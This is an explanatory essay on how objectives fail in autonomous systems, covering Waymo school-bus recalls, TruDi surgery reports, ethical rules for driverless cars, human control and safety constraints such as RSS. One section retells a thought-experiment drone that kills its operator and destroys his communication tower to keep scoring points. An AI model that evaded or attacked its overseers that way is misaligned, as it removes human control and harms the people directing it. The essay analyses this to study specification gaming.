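US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and wait until the lights are off and the arms are back in. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo car going around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six by schools in Atlanta. According to the Austin district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

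Waymo described the fault in its filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

The feature was already in earlier software and had not caused this behaviour. The violations began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the way when the car should have stayed still.

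A new predictor, even a better one, can expose an old flaw in an objective. Suppose a planner subtracts 10 points for blocking a priority vehicle and 2 points for passing a stopped school bus. If the predictor gives a 5% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, waiting loses 0.5 points on average, so the car stays put. If a new predictor raises the estimate to 60%, waiting loses 6 points on average, so the car passes the bus. The weights were wrong all along, but no one would have noticed with the old predictor. A penalty of more than 10 points for passing the bus would have kept the car still whatever the predictor estimated. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software uses weights of this kind or, if it does, what they are.

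Part of the fault was in prediction, but part also seems to have been in the car's priorities. If a city bus really had been stuck behind the Waymo car, the old priorities would still have led it to drive past the children, even with perfect prediction. Waymo's repair supports this reading, because the new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

This case comes closer to specification gaming than the other road cases here, because the car satisfied one part of its objective in a way its designers did not intend. But the public filing does not show whether the car learned this trade-off in training or engineers wrote the priorities themselves, so "bad rule" is the safer classification.

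Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, identified the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions. The two school systems documented 25 violations, more than twice the number of citations, so either many violations never led to a citation or some had other causes.

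Violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin count had reached 23 by late January 2026, and at least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes this sequence. No one was hurt, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

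The worker's answer was wrong, so human error played a part. But a reviewer should also ask why that answer was enough to let the car proceed. A stricter specification would have kept the car stopped while its sensors detected flashing lights or an extended stop arm, or would have required a second person to confirm the answer. NTSB's account does not include what the sensors had detected or how the software weighed the answer, so the objective could also have contributed. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but that does not explain why the car did.

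On 6 November 2026, NHTSA reopened the question of whether the repair worked by beginning recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

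Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true, because most of the incidents could have happened between late November and March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, especially in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations and the district reports them to the police. But schools close for much of the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation.

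The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Suppose NHTSA's count covers those nine weeks and the next 27 school weeks, and that 60% of the incidents fall in the later period. The weekly rate would then have halved, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet had grown. A repair that only halved the rate would still be unsatisfactory, and the real figures could be better or worse.

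A reviewer would need to sort the later incidents by cause. If the cars were still driving on to avoid blocking other vehicles, the repair failed. If remote staff were giving wrong answers, Waymo may have repaired the original fault but left another.

### Other Waymo cases

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The student got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries.

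Even perfect sensors might not have detected the student before she stepped out, so the fifth question is about speed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 1.5 metres from 10 mph, excluding reaction time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. If nothing in the objective made the car slow down where parked or queuing cars could hide children, this was an unspecified case. If the car did slow to a reasonable speed, a careful driver might also have hit her. The investigations have not settled this.

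The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo announced in November 2026. One concerns cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no resulting collisions, but it stopped driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from freeways there, and it was still working on the repair. A reviewer cannot classify the fault because the public account does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway.

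The second recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. A human driver would probably remember the officer and wait for a clear view. The software may have had no rule for what to do when the person giving directions is out of view, which would make this an unspecified case. The description is brief, however, and a sensing error is also possible. Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

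### Sinus surgery: injuries with no established cause

Medical accidents are harder to classify because public records of them are less detailed. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons keep track of their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that then made it, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* reports eight incidents before the change and 100 after it. According to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), at least ten people had been injured by November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information.

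The earlier reports cover about three years and the later ones about four, so the number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. The increase is a reason to investigate, but to tell whether the injury rate rose, a reviewer would also need to know how many operations used the system in each period and whether publicity led hospitals to report more problems. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that device reports to the FDA may be incomplete and are not intended to determine causes.

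Two patients have sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. According to the AI Incident Database, both had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one after an operation in June 2022 and the other on the day of an operation in May 2023. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* reports that Acclarent also denies the allegations and says it distributed the device but did not manufacture it.

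TruDi gives the surgeon information and does not move the instruments. If the allegations are correct and it displayed an instrument in the wrong place, the immediate fault would be a sensing error. The objective could still matter if, for example, the designers had trained the software for low average error when surgeons needed it to be most accurate near an artery. But no public evidence shows that they did. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the position on the screen with the instrument's true position, then examine how the developers had defined acceptable accuracy.

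### The drone that attacked its operator

One of the best-known stories of specification gaming by a weapon describes events that did not happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, which prevented the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers then subtracted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

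The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

The story still clearly illustrates a bad objective. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and earns a point for each one it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. The drone earns seven points if it obeys, but ten if it cuts off the operator and destroys every site. A penalty for killing the operator would leave it with the same incentive to block the orders in any other way. But the arithmetic applies only to a drone that has this invented reward and can learn or plan such an attack. A reviewer should not count the story as an incident.

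### How the cases compare

None of the real cases has been proven to be gaming. Gaming may still happen undetected on roads or in hospitals, since outsiders rarely see the scores that would reveal it. But a reviewer who looks only for gaming would miss most of the faults that investigators have found.

| Case | Would the objective favour the same act with perfect sensing? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
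| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Probably not for the failure to predict her path; yes for the restricted braking when a hazard appears late | Unspecified case, bad rule, sensing error and human error |
| Tesla rolling stops, recalled 2022 | Yes | Bad rule |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | No, according to Exponent's analysis | Sensing error, possibly with an unspecified case |
| Waymo and school buses, before the November 2025 update | Yes, if the car really was blocking a priority vehicle | Bad rule; gaming possible but unproven |
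| Waymo and a school bus, Austin, 12 January 2026 | Unknown | Human error; the role of the software is unknown |
| Waymo's other school-bus incidents after the update | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, recalled November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo and the hidden police officer, recalled November 2026 | Unknown | Probably an unspecified case, possibly with a sensing error |
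| TruDi sinus surgery, reports from 2021 to 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drone attacking its operator, 2023 | Yes, in the story | Gaming, but only in a thought experiment |

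## Choosing ethical rules for risk and human control

Some faults that investigators found in self-driving cars, such as Uber's braking delay and Waymo's priorities around school buses, began as decisions about whose interests came first. Any objective that weighs one outcome against another involves such decisions, whether or not its designers saw them as ethical questions.

Suppose a car can save its passenger 20 seconds by squeezing past a cyclist. Its designers value the passenger's time at $18 an hour, so 20 seconds is worth 10 cents. If they also use the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million per life, the car will squeeze past whenever the added risk of killing the cyclist is below 1 in 116 million. That may be a reasonable limit, but while putting a price on time and life helps designers decide how much risk is acceptable, it doesn't help them decide whether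 the cyclist should bear that risk to save the passenger time.

### The German and European rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, published 20 rules. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, car-company executives and a bishop. Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, and permits licensing only if automated driving is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that prevents critical situations and poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Under rule 7, if harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals where this prevents injury to people.

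Rule 7 is hard to reconcile with Knox and colleagues' suggestion of expressing all outcomes in money, because a large enough repair bill would outweigh a small injury. Designers who want to follow the rule could compare property damage only between paths that are equally safe for people.

The Ethics Commission declined to write a formula for crashes in which someone will be hurt whatever the car does. It concluded in rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. The commission added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not, so a car may not save its passengers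 by swerving into someone on the pavement.

Three years later, a group of experts advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020). The group treats traffic rules as a means to safety, so it recommends that policymakers consider letting a car break a rule for the sake of safety, provided the car can explain why and the courts can judge the decision afterwards (Recommendation 4). Comfort and efficiency do not count as reasons. Crossing a solid line to get around a dangerous obstacle might be allowed, but Tesla's rolling stops would not.

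Recommendation 5 concerns people who suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of time on the road and 15% of deaths, for example, regulators could require carmakers to show how their cars reduce the disparity. The cars might slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if that left other road users with less. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow this only if the cars can detect the group reliably and total harm to any other group does not rise above its current level.

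Bonnefon and colleagues also suggest extra caution around wheelchair users and young children, whose movements are hard to predict. This need not conflict with the German ban on distinctions by age or physical constitution, because the ban covers unavoidable accidents and the extra caution is for ordinary driving. But a planner may use the same cost function for both, and Bonnefon and colleagues note that it is hard to say exactly when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma. If designers simply double the weight on a child's risk, the car will also favor children in an unavoidable crash. It would be safer to program the car to allow for a child moving in more directions, which makes it slow down without giving one life more weight than another.

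Under recommendation 6, a car's behavior in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed these principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. A reviewer should therefore spend more time examining what the car did in the minute before the last second than in the last second itself.

### Spreading everyday risk

A car distributes risk whenever it chooses its speed or its distance from a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this distribution explicit. For each candidate path, it estimates the risk to each road user:

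R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, calculated from a neural network's predictions of where other people will go. H is the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how often similar crashes in US records caused serious injuries. It depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner ignores age and gender. Because the car is much heavier, the formula assigns a 75 kg pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car about 95% of their combined change in speed.

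The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no better option exists. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, discomfort and delay. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk. The cost of risk combines four principles:

- The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, J_B = ΣRᵢ / n, where n is the number of road users.
- The equality principle minimises J_E, the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
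- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. Its cost is J_M = (largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1 and shrinks the term.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks that people create themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. Its term is J_R = ΣrᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is the person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

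The formula is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting the ethical planner's principles equally, and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk.

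The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk estimates. The other vehicles followed fixed paths instead of reacting to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. According to the team's university, TUM (2023), the planner had run only in simulation as of early 2023, and TUM planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle.

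### When the principles disagree

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist or pass wide, nearer to the oncoming car. The numbers below are invented.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 | 0 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004 |
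| Average risk (Bayes) | **0.0002** | 0.00027 |
| Average difference (equality) | 0.0004 | **0.00027** |
| Worst harm (maximin, γ = 1) | 0.6 | **0.2** |

A planner that follows the Bayes principle passes the cyclist closely because the total risk is lower. One that follows the equality principle passes wide because the cyclist then no longer bears all the risk, and one that follows the maximin principle passes wide because the worst possible injury is milder. A planner that combined only the Bayes and equality principles would pass closely whenever the Bayes weight was more than double the equality weight.

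Even with equal weights, the maximin principle has more influence than the others, because its term leaves out probability and its values are therefore hundreds of times larger here. When γ is 1, the Bayes weight would have to be about 6,000 times the maximin weight to outweigh the maximin term, which favors the wide pass. A reviewer therefore needs to know γ as well as the weights.

The car could also wait behind the cyclist, with almost no risk to anyone. Whether it waits depends on the weight given to delay and on the maximum acceptable risk. The car may therefore have to choose between risk to the cyclist and risk to the oncoming driver only because its designers put a high value on the passenger's time.

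An ethical formula needs the same sanity checks as any other objective. Suppose a planner minimizes the sum of the average risk (the Bayes principle) and the difference in risk (the equality principle), weighted equally. If one path gives a pedestrian a risk of 6 in 10,000 and a passenger a risk of 2 in 10,000, the average is 4 and the difference is 4, for a total of 8. If another path raises only the passenger's risk, to 4, the average is 5 and the difference is 2, for a total of 7. The planner prefers the second path, although it makes the passenger worse off and nobody safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. To rule it out, the Bayes weight must be more than double the equality weight. But with those weights, a planner using only these two principles chooses the close pass, and only the maximin principle still protects the cyclist.

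As printed in 2022, the responsibility term has a similar flaw. Geisslinger and colleagues meant it to reduce the weight the planner gives to a careless person's risk without rewarding the planner for endangering that person. However, the formula divides the Bayes term, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With two road users, the Bayes term adds half of a jaywalker's risk. If the planner assigns the jaywalker a responsibility of 0.6, the responsibility term subtracts 0.6 of the same risk, so the two terms together reward the planner for increasing the danger to the jaywalker. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users would fix this.

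A good reason to consider responsibility is that people who know a car will always stop may start stepping out in front of it. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker.

Some designers use a strict ranking instead of weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their risks in that order. If cyclists came first, such a planner would choose the wide pass even if it were a hundred times more dangerous for the people in the cars. A ranking is easier to explain than a set of weights, but it can greatly increase the risk to one group for a very small reduction in the risk to another.

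Planners can also differ in whose risk they measure. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that risk in motion planning often means potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, and proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's perspective. A reviewer could similarly test a proposed manoeuvre by calculating its risk from a cyclist's perspective.

### Who should choose the weights

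Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights open and want all road users to agree on them. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different weights. Individual choice is risky because passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them by putting everyone else at greater risk. It seems reasonable to let a passenger choose a gentler or slower ride, but not how much danger a cyclist should face.

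*Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) gives a more basic argument for involving other people. It distinguishes uncertainty about norms from indeterminacy. If people already agree on how much room a car should leave a cyclist, a system can in principle learn the answer from their behaviour. If they have never settled the question, more data or better mathematics will not supply an answer, and people have to deliberate and decide. Dobbe and colleagues argue that everyone the system affects should have a way to help shape the design criteria, and that developers should keep listening to them after the system is in use.

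For a driverless car, that includes people who will never ride in it. They can judge the consequences of a setting, even if they can't be expected to judge whether w_E should be 0.3 or 0.5. A company could tell a meeting of cyclists, wheelchair users, bus drivers and passengers that one setting leaves 1.5 metres when overtaking and adds 40 seconds to an average trip, while another leaves 1 metre and adds 10 seconds.

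Organised groups may dominate deliberative meetings, and a majority of motorists could vote to put more risk on a minority of cyclists. Rules such as the German ban on distinguishing between victims help by limiting what a majority may choose. The Ethics Commission also wanted the guidance for programming automated vehicles to be made public and reviewed by an independent body.

### Surgery and the individual patient

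Surgery differs ethically from driving because the patient bears most of the risk, stands to gain most of the benefit and can usually consent beforehand. A surgeon also owes a duty to the individual patient, so a robot's low average complication rate does not by itself justify what it does to that patient.

Suppose that cutting more widely around a tumour lowers the chance that it returns from 10% to 6%, but raises the chance of permanent nerve damage from 5% to 15%. The wide cut is better only for a patient who considers nerve damage less than 40% as bad as the tumour's return. If the nerve controls the voice, a retired accountant and a professional singer might reasonably disagree about how bad the damage would be. If the designers fix the relative weight of the two harms in the robot's objective, they make the choice for both patients.

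Informed consent should cover how a surgical robot weighs outcomes, such as bleeding against speed, as well as the use of the robot. The surgeon needs to know what the robot's objective favours, explain to the patient what that means for outcomes, and be able to change the plan. Consent can't make up for a bad objective, because a patient has no practical way to check how the robot weighs outcomes. In an emergency, the patient may not be able to consent at all.

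Alejandro Granados, Prokar Dasgupta and colleagues at King's College London argued in a 2026 analysis in *Frontiers in Science* that surgeons must remain the chief decision-makers. The journal summarises the analysis in *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*. The researchers expect robots to become more autonomous and surgeons to move towards supervision, coordination and high-level decisions. They want AI systems to show each team member different information according to role, so that the chain of authority stays clear. They also hope that predictive AI will let surgeons see the likely results of an action before taking it.

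This would suit decisions that leave time for thought, such as where to cut. It is less convincing for fast movements that the surgeon could stop only after the damage was done. A surgeon who mostly supervises may also lose the practice needed to take over. Interventions can also make things worse. If surgeons overrule a robot 100 times and are right in only 30, patients would have been better off overall without the interventions, assuming the errors are equally serious. Hospitals should record how overruled decisions turn out as well as how often they occur.

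### Meaningful human control

Many people want a human supervisor to do more than sit near the controls, and call this meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about weapons. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses it as one safeguard alongside design limits and oversight throughout a system's life. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

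By this standard, holding the steering wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Uber's operator in Tempe could take the wheel at any time, but the software began its one-second braking delay without an alert. An engineer who decides that a driverless car may not operate in fog exercises real control without being in the car.

One argument for human control is that a person may recognise a situation the designers never considered and see that following the system's objective would defeat its purpose. The Ethics Commission also doubted that software could replace a responsible driver's moral judgement in a dilemma. If no person has control, it may also be unclear who is accountable for an injury.

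The practical objection is that people supervise machines badly. In a simulator study cited by Bonnefon and colleagues, the automation failed just before a curve, leaving drivers two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. A car travelling at 43 mph, as the Uber car was, covers 38 metres in that time. Supervisors with enough time to react may still defer to the machine because of automation bias, or give it a wrong answer, as Waymo's remote worker did in Austin.

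A second objection is that a human operator may take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

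The Tempe crash partly fits this description. The official probable cause was the operator's inattention, although Uber had chosen the braking delay. But the operator was also responsible for watching television on duty. Elish warns against ending the inquiry with the person nearest the accident, who may still share the blame.

Defenders of human control can answer both objections by changing what they ask of people. Bonnefon and colleagues would hand a decision to a human operator only if the operator has enough time and information, and never for tasks people are unsuited to. They cite other simulator studies in which professional truck drivers responded well to timely requests to take over in non-critical situations. The German rules require designers to make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary, and require the car to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency. Rule 16 also calls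 for a record of who was in control and when, which makes it harder to blame an operator for something the software did.

These changes move much of the human control to an earlier stage, when people choose the objective, set its limits and decide where the system may run. The people who make those decisions should also take more of the blame when the system causes harm. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend mapping the obligations of everyone involved and preventing both impunity and scapegoating. Decisions made months earlier can't cover a case nobody foresaw, so a system that might meet such cases needs either a safe way to stop and wait for help or a supervisor who has shown in realistic tests that they can intervene in time. Laws such as the EU AI Act can require human oversight, but that requirement doesn't make supervisors react faster.

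### Human judgement over weapons

The same problem is most serious in weapons, and governments have mostly responded with general language. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticised the directive for leaving that phrase unclear. Most autonomous weapons also needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions included supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role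 For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised that April, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

In November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering any "major military operation" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A single drone strike might fall under the first version but not the second. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is broader still, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries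 should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Under any of these versions, human involvement could mean an officer glancing at a machine's targets for a few seconds before approving them.

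## Limiting what the system may do

Once designers have decided how much harm is acceptable, they can build the decision into a system as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty subtracts points for harm, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, as with the collision penalties that Knox and colleagues checked. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect however much reward it would gain by breaking it. In reinforcement learning, the usual constrained form is

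maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward from a trip or an operation, C is the total harm on some chosen measure, E means the average over many trips or operations, and d is the limit.

### When no penalty works

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a fixed penalty is often the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement, partly because there may be no penalty that produces the behaviour the designers want.

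| Style | Reward per trip | Injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 |

The designers will accept one injury per million trips, so they want the moderate style. If they subtract c points for each injury per million trips, the moderate style scores 4 − c and the fast style scores 10 − 2c. The moderate style beats the slow one only if c is below 4, and beats the fast one only if c is above 6, so no value of c makes it score highest. If the designers instead rule out any style with more than one injury per million trips, the moderate style scores highest among those left.

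Penalties also take more work to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried landed on 70%. They then used a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight during training when the average is below 70% and lowers it when the average is above. This method landed on 70% with 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

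Their third argument is about accountability. A regulator can check a claim like "at most one injury per million trips", and a company that relaxes it has to change the number. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues would still use penalties for preferences, such as a smooth ride. They also concede that constrained training can be unstable, and that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, a weakness that penalties share.

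### Why a limit on average harm permits disasters

The constrained form above limits only the average harm. If the car in the example may choose its style at random before each trip, it can drive fast on half its trips and slowly on the rest. It then causes an average of one injury per million trips, which meets the limit, and earns 5 points per trip, more than the moderate style. This mixture is therefore the better choice under the constraint, even though the risk of injury on the fast trips is twice the limit.

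Suppose a surgical robot must keep average blood loss below 50 ml. If 99 patients lose 30 ml each and one loses 2,000 ml, the average is 49.7 ml and the robot has met its limit.

Designers can instead limit the probability of a severe event, such as losing more than 500 ml of blood, or limit the harm at the worst moment of each operation. These limits are stricter but harder to check, because severe events are rare. Any limit covers only the harm that C measures, so a robot that stays within a limit on bleeding may still damage a nerve.

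### A safe following distance

Some limits for cars come from physics instead of training. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from the fact that no car can make itself absolutely safe, since a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

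It has five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. The first rule becomes a formula for the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

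Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres during its response time and speeds up to 21.5 m/s, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

If the designers assume that their car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to about 24 metres. The formula is the same, so the designers are judging what is safe when they choose its parameters. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the car in front at about 12 m/s (45 km/h).

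Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness, and want regulators to set them. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would raise the distance in the example to 68 metres, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS requires the rear car, after its response time, to brake by at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short, because cars side by side in neighboring lanes can be too close lengthwise without being in danger.

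Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that no collisions occur along the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about machines whose software controls physical motion.

### Where the proof stops

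A proof covers only the model it is about, and the original proof assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the original formula can miss a crash when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares where the two cars come to rest and they could collide before that. If b is 8 and B is 4 in the example above, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.4 metres because it is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake.

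Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula, but a car still rarely has the right numbers to put into it. The car in front may have upgraded brakes, and the car behind may have worn tyres or be on ice. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman's team calculated safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car could brake. Designers who always assumed the worst would build a car so cautious that few people would want to use it.

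One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry pavement or a hill with possible ice, and prove safety separately for each. The car then has to recognise which category it is in. It may get this wrong, but the designers know where the uncertainty is.

The formula also depends on the car's perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that RSS cannot guarantee its first rule if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. The following-distance rule also makes the rear driver responsible, so a car that often brakes sharply for no reason can satisfy the rule and still get hit from behind.

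### Ranking rules that conflict

Ranking a car's rules lets it pick the least bad option when every available action would break a strict constraint. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which its authors used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

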